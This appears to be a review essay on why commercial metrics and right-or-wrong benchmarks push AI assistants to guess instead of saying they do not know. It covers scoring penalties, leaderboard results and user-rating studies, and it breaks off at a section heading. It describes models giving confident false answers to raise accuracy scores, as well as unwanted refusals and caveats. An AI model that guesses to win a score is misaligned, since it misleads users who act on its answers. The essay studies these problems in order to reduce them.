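# Commercial pressure on AI assistants to answer rather than say they do not know

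## What an assistant can do when it is unsure, and what companies measure

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word. Most of the answers are useful, but some contain hallucinations, which are false statements stated as fact that usually read as smoothly as true ones. An assistant could avoid some of these errors by saying that it does not know.

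Companies that sell assistants have a reason to want them to admit when they don't know, because a confident falsehood can lose a company money and trust. But people come to an assistant for answers, and companies judge the product partly by ratings, return visits and finished tasks. If those numbers drop whenever the assistant says "I don't know", a company that tunes it to raise them may train it to guess, perhaps without meaning to. How strong that pressure is depends on exactly what each number measures.

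### Five ways to respond

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models recognise questions they cannot answer, gives the example of a dog prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give the dog but leaves out its weight.

An assistant could give a plain answer, such as 50 mg, which is right only if the dog weighs 10 kg. It could hedge by giving the same number with a warning that it assumes a dog of that weight. It could give a partial answer, explaining that the dose in milligrams is five times her weight in kilograms. It could ask a clarifying question about her weight. Or it could abstain and say that it has too little information to name a dose.

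In the dog example, asking the user is plainly better than abstaining, but asking doesn't help with every question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers who wrote the paper. The chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong. No follow-up question to the user would have helped, so the chatbot could only guess, give a hedged guess or abstain.

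Researchers use "abstention" broadly. Kirichenko and colleagues apply it to caveats and partial answers as well as to "I don't know". *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), extends it further to include a model declining because the answer might do harm. A narrower sense works better for studying commercial pressure, in which abstention means declining to answer because the assistant lacks the knowledge or evidence.

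### Abstention, refusal and disclaimer

An assistant refuses when a rule or safety policy forbids the answer, whatever the model knows. More knowledge would therefore let it answer a question it had abstained from, but not one it had refused. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "epistemic abstention" from "safety refusal" and notes that a model may refuse a request it could carry out.

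A disclaimer is a general warning attached to an answer, and it need not reflect any doubt about that answer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted disclaimers saying that the model is not a medical professional and cannot replace one. They searched for set phrases and did not count answers that only advised seeing a doctor. In answers to 500 medical questions, the rate fell from 26.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model they tested, to 0.97 percent across the 2025 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached the warning to 80.7 percent of its answers on mental health and to 0.3 percent of those on medication safety and drug interactions. The warning probably depended on the topic, since it is hard to believe that the model was that much surer about drug interactions. The decline is therefore good evidence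 that boilerplate disappeared, but weak evidence about whether models admit ignorance less often, which the researchers did not measure.

To a user, these can all feel like the same obstacle, which may be why company announcements group them together. A single passage of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which introduced an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, promised fewer refusals, disclaimers, caveats and "dead ends". Its main example is a request for help with long-distance archery calculations. The older model holds back because the numbers might make a weapon more effective. This is a safety refusal, unrelated to whether the model can do the physics, so the example doesn't show whether the new model also says "I don't know" less often.

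Outside auditors also blur these categories. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests how chatbots handle false claims in the news. Under the scoring rules in its *AI False Claims Monitor*, a "non-response" can be a chatbot saying that it lacks context or simply that it cannot answer. The first sounds like abstention, but the second could equally be a refusal. NewsGuard counts a false claim as misinformation even if the chatbot repeats it with a caveat.

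NewsGuard has also scored non-responses differently in different audits. Its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) counts non-responses as failures, reporting a "fail rate" of 25 percent, made up of 20 percent false claims and 5 percent non-responses. But in an audit of 19 Russian disinformation narratives, according to an account carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, NewsGuard put chatbots that avoided responding in the "No Misinformation" category, along with those that debunked the claim.

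### Where the behaviour is set

Several layers of an assistant affect whether it answers, and a company controls all of them to some degree.

The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. OpenAI explains that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, and that the model sees only examples of fluent language. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, but the model can still produce a date in the right format, and next-word prediction does not train it to hold back.

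Developers then train the model to behave like an assistant by giving it example answers to imitate and by using preference training, which pushes it towards responses that people, or a model imitating them, rate higher. Either step can teach the model to abstain. Wen and colleagues describe work in which researchers replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and trained it on the result. The model became better at abstaining, but this kind of training can also make a model decline questions it could have answered.

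Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage, abstained on unanswerable questions. Imitation and preference training both tended to raise the abstention rate, except where the question lacked necessary context, as with the dog. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, lowered the rate. They also found that abstention was 24 percent worse on average in two models trained for step-by-step reasoning than in the models they were built from. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the automatic judge that scored them agreed with human labels only 88 percent of the time, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

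Some abstentions do not reflect real uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an extra option to a question can make a model abstain on a problem it can solve, even when its written reasoning contains the correct answer. A company that removed these abstentions would improve its product, so a falling abstention rate does not by itself show that an assistant has started guessing.

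A company can change how an assistant behaves without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation that users normally do not see. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that described when a model should abstain from answering. It led models to abstain more often without causing many needless abstentions.

Product features also affect how often an assistant declines to answer, web search most of all. A model without search has no information about events after its training data ends, so it may have to decline questions about them. With search, it nearly always finds something to base an answer on, though the source may be unreliable. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that non-responses among ten leading chatbots fell from 31 percent in August 2024 to zero a year later, and links the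 drop to search. The non-response figure includes both replies that cited a data cutoff and refusals to discuss a sensitive topic, so some of the drop may come from looser refusal rules.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models, that is on by default and leads the model to respond that it has too little information. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal suppresses the circuit and the model answers. An unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, does not suppress it, and the model declines. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" signal, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information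 about the person. The finding covers one model, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

### What the three measures record

Product teams had terms for describing success long before chatbots. *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale*, a 2010 paper by Google researchers Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu, sorted the measures for web products into categories, and three of its distinctions also apply well to chatbots.

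- Engagement is how often and how long people use a product. The Gmail team, for example, tracked the share of active users who visited on five or more days in a week. Rodden and colleagues listed retention, the share of users still present some time later, separately, but both come from records of visits and can go together here.
- User satisfaction is what people report about the product, through surveys or a thumbs-up button.
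- Task completion is whether people finished what they set out to do.

All three appear in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company says it cares more about whether users did what they came to do than about how long they stayed. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Having withdrawn an update that made the model too agreeable, it wants to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether someone liked an answer in the moment. The post gives no method for telling whether users did what they came to do, which is the hardest of these to measure. Rodden and colleagues had already warned that one often cannot tell from server logs which task a user was attempting.

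Suppose now that the assistant abstains. Engagement data contain no entry for this. They show a session, some messages, and later a return visit or none. A user who rephrases the question three times in frustration even adds to the message count. (Rodden and colleagues make a similar point about page views, which can rise because people are lost.)

When an assistant says it does not know, the user sees this immediately and can press thumbs-down, so it can show up in satisfaction data right away. A wrong answer gets a thumbs-down only if the user notices the error, and people mostly ask about things they do not already know. This difference exists even if no one at the company prefers guesses.

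Measures of task completion depend on who decides that the task is finished. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* describes the dashboard of Copilot Studio, a tool businesses use to build their own assistants. One panel shows the answer rate, the split between answered and unanswered questions. Another sorts sessions by outcome. In assistants that use generative AI to plan their steps, a session counts as "resolved implied" if it times out while no plan is waiting for the user's input. Read literally, these rules could mean that an abstention counts as unanswered in one panel and resolved in the other if the user gives up and leaves. If the user ignores a clarifying question, the session could count as abandoned, although asking the question may have been the better response.

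### A thousand questions

A small example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose users ask an assistant 1,000 questions, and the model knows the answers to 700. If it guesses on the other 300 and is right 30 percent of the time, it gets 90 of them right and 210 wrong.

| | Always answer | Abstain on the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 790 | 700 |
| Wrong | 210 | 0 |
| Unanswered | 0 | 300 |
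| Answer rate | 100% | 70% |
| Right, as a share of all questions | 79% | 70% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 79% | 100% |

Guessing gives a higher answer rate and higher plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, while abstaining gives fewer errors and makes the remaining answers more reliable. Abstaining would also score higher on a test that took off more than three-sevenths of a point for each wrong answer. Hedging on the 300 gives the same figures as guessing because the table doesn't measure warnings, though a warning might matter a great deal to a user deciding whether to act on the answer.

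The example favors abstention because it assumes that the model can perfectly distinguish what it knows from what it does not. Real models make mistakes when they try to do this. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model abstained on 1 percent of questions, answered 24 percent correctly and got 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent, answered 22 percent correctly and got 26 percent wrong. Its error rate was about two thirds lower than the older model's, but its accuracy was two percentage points lower.

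To compare satisfaction scores, assume that users give a thumbs-up to any answer they believe and a thumbs-down to every abstention and every error they catch. If they catch no errors, guessing gets 1,000 thumbs-up and abstaining gets 700. If they catch every error, guessing still leads by 790 to 700, because a thumbs-down for a false answer counts the same as one for "I don't know". Abstaining scores higher only if some users give abstentions a thumbs-up. More than 90 of the 300 abstentions would need one if users caught every error, and more than 195 if they caught half. Task completion gives similar results. Guessing leads by 1,000 to 700 if the company counts any answer as a finished task, and by 790 to 700 if it counts only correct ones.

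Engagement is the only measure that can't be worked out from the example, because it depends on what people do next. Guessing produces 210 wrong answers, and abstaining produces 300 non-answers. If each question comes from a different user, abstaining keeps more users only if a wrong answer is at least 1.43 times as likely as an "I don't know" to make someone leave. That likelihood must be calculated across everyone who gets a wrong answer, including those who never find out it was wrong.

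## How test scores reward guessing

Ratings and return visits come from a product already in use. Well before release, developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks report accuracy, and in the thousand-question example, guessing beat abstaining on that measure by 790 to 700.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this way of scoring helps confident falsehoods persist in today's assistants. Their article in *Nature* revises a preprint that OpenAI released in September 2025. Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI, so this is partly a company's account of its own product's faults. They attribute much of the problem to tests that the whole industry shares, but the validity of their mathematics doesn't depend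 on who wrote it.

### What a guess is worth

If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p points from answering and zero from abstaining. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Under this scoring, guessing never lowers the expected score, and raises it whenever the guess has any chance of being right. This remains true if the model can search the web, as OpenAI notes, because some searches find nothing and a guess still scores better on average than "I don't know".

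The remedy is to take points off for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p). That is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This fraction is the confidence threshold, the probability of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining. Calling it t and solving for L gives

L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 0.5 therefore needs a penalty of 1 point, a threshold of 0.75 needs 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs 9. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

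In the thousand-question example, a penalty of 3 gives each of the 300 guesses an expected score of 0.3 − 3 × 0.7, or −1.8. With the same answers as before, the guesser's total drops from 790 to 160, while the model that abstains keeps its 700.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. India's JEE entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT have done it, and Kalai and colleagues trace the idea in computing back to 1970. The hard part is choosing the size of the penalty. An invented capacity limit for an elevator does more damage than an invented acronym, so any single penalty will be too strict for some uses and too lenient for others.

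### Why models have so much to guess about

Scoring rules matter more because models often lack an answer. Pretraining leaves gaps in their knowledge even when every sentence in the training text is true, and Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting errors.

The proof in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a model that generates text to judge whether statements are valid. A statement counts as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain cut-off. Some of these judgements will be wrong, and the proof shows that the model's rate of false statements must be at least roughly twice its rate of misjudgement. Misjudgements are unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If someone's birthday was missing from the training text, the model has no basis for telling it from the 364 wrong dates.

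The number of such facts missing from the training text can be estimated from those that appear only once. Suppose someone goes through old newspapers and notes every birthday they mention. If everyone in the notes turns up many times, the newspapers have probably covered nearly everyone they ever will. If a fifth of the notes concern people who turn up exactly once, there must be many more people who haven't turned up yet. Alan Turing worked out that the share of items seen once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Its errors need not be on the birthdays it saw once, because their share only indicates how many it never saw.

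The full inequality subtracts small corrections for sample size and for the number of possible wrong answers. With 364 wrong dates per person and a billion training examples, these corrections total about one percentage point. The inequality also subtracts a term for poor calibration, so it constrains only a model whose probabilities match how often things are true. Pretraining aims for that match, but a finished assistant need not have it. OpenAI points out that a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

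The theorem doesn't account for every kind of error either. Models are notorious for inventing book and article references, even though real references usually appear many times in training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### What ten benchmarks count

The same researchers examined four leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Two of them, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, were collections of other people's tests. The others were SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. Of the ten evaluations these leaderboards yielded, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

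The tenth was WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. This is a reading of the instructions, as the researchers did not submit abstentions to see what marks they got.

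Ten popular tests are a small sample, and some tests do credit abstention. One in the wider HELM collection has a question about who probably planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim are seen fleeing the explosion, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. But that test is on a separate safety leaderboard, not the one HELM features first. Humanity's Last Exam also reports how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy, but this is no substitute for penalizing wrong answers, because a model that got every question wrong with zero confidence would have perfect calibration.

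### The price of holding back

In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, the cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini was slightly less accurate than the older o4-mini but made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues reran both models on all 4,326 questions, first with the question alone and then with an added instruction to always make a best guess.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question: right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
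| Plain question: wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Plain question: no answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Told to guess: right | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Told to guess: wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Told to guess: no answer | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The older model scores higher when the question is asked plainly, but the newer one is slightly ahead when both have to guess, so the newer model's lower accuracy came from declining to answer. Declining was reasonable, because most of the guesses it had been withholding were wrong. The instruction to guess led it to answer about an additional 62 percent of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by less than 6 points, so roughly one in eleven of those extra answers was correct.

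Deducting one point per error would reverse the first result, with GPT-5-mini scoring −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. Both would still do worse than a model that always abstained and scored zero.

### Putting the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the questions in existing benchmarks, which they call an "open rubric". They prefer this to creating another hallucination test, because a few such tests would be outweighed by all the accuracy tests that developers already use. A question might end with a note that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" gets zero. A rule that instead gives 75 percent credit for abstaining creates the same incentive. A good model should then guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large, as a student does in an exam.

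They tested the idea on four models with a simple way of reducing hallucinations. The model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table gives average scores per question without this method and then with it.

| | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | One-point penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
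| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score on ordinary accuracy, even though it reduces the model's errors. A team that chose between versions by accuracy would reject the version with the check.

The gains in the middle column are less impressive than they look because they come from having a second try. Abstaining is pointless when the rule says that errors carry no penalty, so the researchers switched to a different check that picks the better of the two answers. A one-point penalty favoured the original check even when the question did not mention the penalty, and GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.28. Penalties alone would fix the incentive in this experiment. Stating the rule also makes the remaining accuracy tests fairer to cautious models. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nine points of accuracy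 just from being told that it should guess.

When the penalty rose to 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check because they still answered too often. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to guess less when a prompt includes a scoring rule but keep guessing in ordinary conversation.

### A leaderboard that takes points off

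Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, built a benchmark around such a penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. Models answer from memory, without search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better.

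Another model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The index is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions. An incorrect answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50 percent likely to be correct. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" with the same penalty in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

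The hallucination rate is easier to misread because it leaves out the questions the model got right. It is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total of incorrect answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. A rate of 80 percent means that four out of five of those responses were wrong, not that 80 percent of all the model's answers were wrong.

The index score and the hallucination rate can each mislead on their own. At the launch in November 2025, a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero on the index and come fourth out of 36. In a later table on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent. It probably declined to answer almost every question it didn't know, which would have been most of the test.

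The index is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so subtracting the index from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. The last two columns below come from that arithmetic, except for the hallucination rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which Artificial Analysis reports directly. The missing figures for these two models can be calculated from their reported rates.

| Model and test version | Index | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
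|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, v1 | −10 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, v1 | 5 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, v1 | 33 | 55% | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, v1 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 54 | 59% | 5% | 11% |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 24 April 2026, two days after the *Nature* article, as the blog Live in the Future noted. The model set an accuracy record on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* and came third on its index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26). It answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5 had, but was no more likely to abstain when it didn't have the right answer.

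Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored only 13 on a reliability benchmark in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, with accuracy of 53 percent, 14 points above Grok 4's. Its successor scored 33 with about the same accuracy, so nearly all of the 20-point rise came from giving fewer wrong answers.

OpenAI's next generation also improved. GPT-6 Astra led the last version-1 table with a score of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Astra was not among the three most accurate entries, so its accuracy was at most 65 percent and its hallucination rate at most 60 percent.

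In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its *AA-Omniscience* test, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon led version 1.1 of the test with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 would have ranked first on accuracy alone, about nine points above Carbon, but it gave a wrong answer almost five times as often. With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, the same answers would give Carbon about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

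### Abstention within one company's range

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* that models from the same company can differ enormously in how often they abstain. All of these models face much the same public tests, which suggests that the tests alone don't determine how often a model abstains.

Their benchmark, from October 2026, has 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from research on the Arctic. Each question comes in two forms, one with the right answer among the options and one with a fourth wrong answer in its place. Both forms include the option "I abstain from answering". Eight models answered both forms of every question three times. When the right answer was available, they abstained at the following rates.

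| Model | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

OpenAI's models are at both ends of the list. The published rates imply that Astra got about 34 percent of these questions right and 3 percent wrong, while Sol got about 58 percent right and 42 percent wrong. Sol is easily ahead on accuracy, but if each error loses a point, Astra leads by about 31 to 15. A user who needed an answer to every question might still prefer Sol, but one who planned to act on the answers without checking them would be much better off with Astra.

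Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1, so a high abstention rate did not necessarily reflect good judgement. Most models seem to answer or abstain at a rate that depends little on whether a valid option is there. The questions may contain errors, since language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic scientist reviewed a sample. Wilcox and colleagues also tried only one prompt. Errors in the questions could change the accuracy figures, but they can hardly explain a gap of 63 points between models that were given the same questions.

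### Whether models follow a stated rule

Open rubrics depend on a model's ability to read a threshold, estimate its own chance of being right and compare the two. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this ability in four small open models, each saved at three stages of training after pretraining. All twelve versions answered short factual questions under the wording that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

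At a threshold of 0.75, the twelve versions abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. Moon then added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or with "I abstain", and the rate rose to 91 percent. The line did not make them follow the threshold, however. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should make a model more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 without it.

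The models might have been bad at estimating their chances of being correct, so Moon gave each model the probability that its earlier answer was correct. The prompt also included that answer and the scoring rule, and Moon asked the model whether to answer or abstain. The average was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Training helped only partly. Moon trained one of the models to answer or abstain according to the threshold in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, it answered 1 percent of the questions. Putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised that to more than 93 percent. A version trained on more thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but the same instruction undid that too.

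Moon also tried having a separate program, rather than the model, decide when to abstain. Moon corrected the model's confidence using questions with known answers, and the program compared the result with the threshold. This worked well at a threshold of 0.5 when those questions were the same kind as the test questions. When they came from an easier set of trivia questions, the method did worse at 0.75 than adding the "I abstain" line. A company that wanted to control abstention this way would need recent, labelled examples of what its users ask.

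Most of these models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a few had up to 32 billion. The larger commercial models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose, in all but one case, so open rubrics may work better for frontier models. But if a benchmark reports only how often models abstain, readers could easily mistake a reaction to wording for good judgement, and a developer could improve the score with one line of text.

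### From rank to revenue

Higher benchmark scores become commercially valuable in stages, and the early stages are better documented. Developers first use scores to choose between versions of a model. Kalai and colleagues say that scores also guide the choice of data, architecture and algorithms, and three of these four researchers have seen this from inside a leading company. Developers then advertise the results. SimpleQA's designers did not intend accuracy to be its headline figure, but it often is. The *Nature* article cites Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

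Buyers then see the rankings. Artificial Analysis plots its index against the cost per task and shades the "most attractive quadrant", which makes sense only if people use the chart to choose a model. Kalai and colleagues offer no sales figures, so the link between a higher rank and more customers is an inference. That inference is reasonable for developers who pick a model from a table, but weaker for people who open ChatGPT out of habit.

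Competition could increase or reduce this pressure. The gap between top models is shrinking, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and companies increasingly have to compete on cost, reliability and usefulness. Competing on reliability favours models that decline to answer when they are unsure. But small differences in score also matter more when models are close. When GPT-5.5 took the accuracy record with 57 percent, the next two entries had 56, and a few more lucky guesses per hundred questions would have changed the order.

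The rankings are changing too. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an overall Intelligence Index. In version 4.0 it dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the ten tests in the 2025 survey, and added AA-Omniscience, as the education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. AA-Omniscience v1.1 is now one of nine tests in the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that guesses wildly therefore loses points in at least one prominent ranking. The loss is probably modest, since the other eight tests include several coding and computer tasks where stopping early is unlikely to earn any points.

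### How much benchmarks can explain

The incentive to guess under accuracy scoring follows from arithmetic, and the survey of leaderboards gives good evidence that such scoring was the norm in 2025. But Kalai and colleagues did not test the effect on training directly, for example by training two copies of a model, one for accuracy and one for a penalised score, and comparing how often they abstained. Their experiment shows that relying on accuracy would lead a developer to reject a useful safeguard, but not that any developer has done so.

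The incentive to guess also varies more than the simple rule suggests. Abstaining lowers a model's expected score by its chance of guessing correctly, so the loss is smallest on the questions it is least likely to get right. GPT-5-mini gave up less than 6 points of accuracy by leaving 63 percent of SimpleQA unanswered. OpenAI released it anyway, and later released Astra, which gave up far more on the Arctic questions. Both releases went against the incentive from accuracy tests, which penalize caution somewhat but leave companies largely free to choose it.

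Right-or-wrong grading has noncommercial origins. Many of these tests come from academic researchers, and a single correct answer is easy to mark. Companies add commercial pressure when they select and sell models by their scores. Better scoring would remove that reason to guess, but it would not change how users respond after release. The computer scientist Wei Xing has objected that users would abandon an assistant that admitted ignorance as often as it should.

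## Whether users leave an assistant that says it does not know

In September 2025, the month OpenAI released its paper, Wei Xing argued that users would leave ChatGPT if it abstained whenever its confidence fell below a sensible threshold. Xing estimated that it might then decline 30 percent of queries. People used to getting an answer to almost everything would lose patience and move to a rival that still gave them one. Estimating confidence also takes extra computation, so the company would pay more to run a product that fewer people wanted.

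The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary on the same paper, takes the opposite view of the market. It asks readers to imagine how valuable ChatGPT would be if they could count on it to either tell the truth or admit ignorance. Such an assistant would be much better than the one Xing has in mind. No current model is that reliable, and an assistant that often abstained and still made mistakes could annoy people without earning their trust.

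### Where the 30 percent comes from

The figure does not follow from OpenAI's paper. The closest number in the paper is the 20 percent in the birthday example, which OpenAI chose only as an illustration and which applies to a model fresh from pretraining, not to a finished assistant. Some ChatGPT queries, such as requests to rewrite an email, do not ask for facts at all. To estimate a share of all queries from the 20 percent, Xing would need to know how many ask for obscure facts and how often a web search would find those facts.

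Abstention rates also depend heavily on the questions. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of SimpleQA, but few people use chatbots mainly to ask test questions. The 30 percent figure could be right for some product with some confidence threshold, but it is a guess. The argument doesn't really depend on that figure, since people might also leave an assistant that abstained 10 percent of the time.

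The point about computing costs is sounder, though it depends on the method. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried roughly doubles the computation needed to write answers. A model that has learned to abstain in a single pass avoids the extra computation, and "I don't know" takes little computation to write because it is so short.

That leaves the claim about users, which is the important one.

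### Votes and ratings

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models, see both replies side by side and vote for the better one. Stefan Pasch analysed about 50,000 of these votes in 2025. According to the summary by Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8 percent of their comparisons, while the usual rate was 36 percent. (Ties presumably explain why the usual rate is below half.)

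That is a heavy penalty, but it applies to safety refusals, which can feel like a reprimand. Users may be more forgiving of a model that says it does not know. As Kireyev notes, Pasch's comparison also makes no causal adjustment, and the questions that provoke refusals are unlikely to be typical. The Arena is also an unusually harsh setting for a model that holds back, because the rival's answer is already on the screen, whereas a ChatGPT user would have to go elsewhere for one.

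In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 American adults to rate their satisfaction with replies from an AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Each participant saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies that the researchers had prepared in advance. Some replies were correct and some were false. In four of the five groups, a few replies said that the AI was unable to answer. Two of those groups also saw a reason, which was either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

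The published averages imply scores of about 3.8 for a correct answer, 3.0 for a false one and 1.4 for no answer. Participants rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than correct ones, on another five-point scale, but still liked them much better than no answer.

Giving a reason for abstaining helped when the assistant rarely abstained. With two abstentions in 18 replies, a reason raised satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. The assistant that abstained twice and gave reasons still had slightly lower average satisfaction across all its replies than the one that always answered (3.21 against 3.38).

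On these numbers, a company that cared only about ratings would not want its assistant to abstain, even if it abstained only when its answer would have been false. Each time an explained abstention replaced a false answer, the rating would fall from 3.0 to 1.9.

But the experiment left out most of what makes abstention worthwhile. Participants had not asked the questions themselves, and nothing happened to them if they believed a wrong answer. In every group, half of the answers given were false, so the abstaining assistants were no more reliable when they did answer than the one that always answered. Nahar and colleagues report that participants correctly gave the abstaining assistants no extra credit for accuracy.

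People who scored high on a questionnaire about disliking uncertainty gave lower overall ratings to assistants that said they did not know, and were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. If this holds outside the laboratory, the customers who complain most about "I don't know" are also the most likely to be misled by a guess.

The wording of a refusal can soften users' reactions, but only partly. In 2024, Wester and colleagues had about 105 people judge different ways of denying a request. According to Nahar and colleagues' summary of the results, people found curt denials the most frustrating and preferred replies that explained the problem or pointed somewhere else. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, found a similar pattern for safety refusals. People thought better of a refusal when it came with an explanation, but still preferred an assistant that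 did what they had asked.

### Whether people still take its advice

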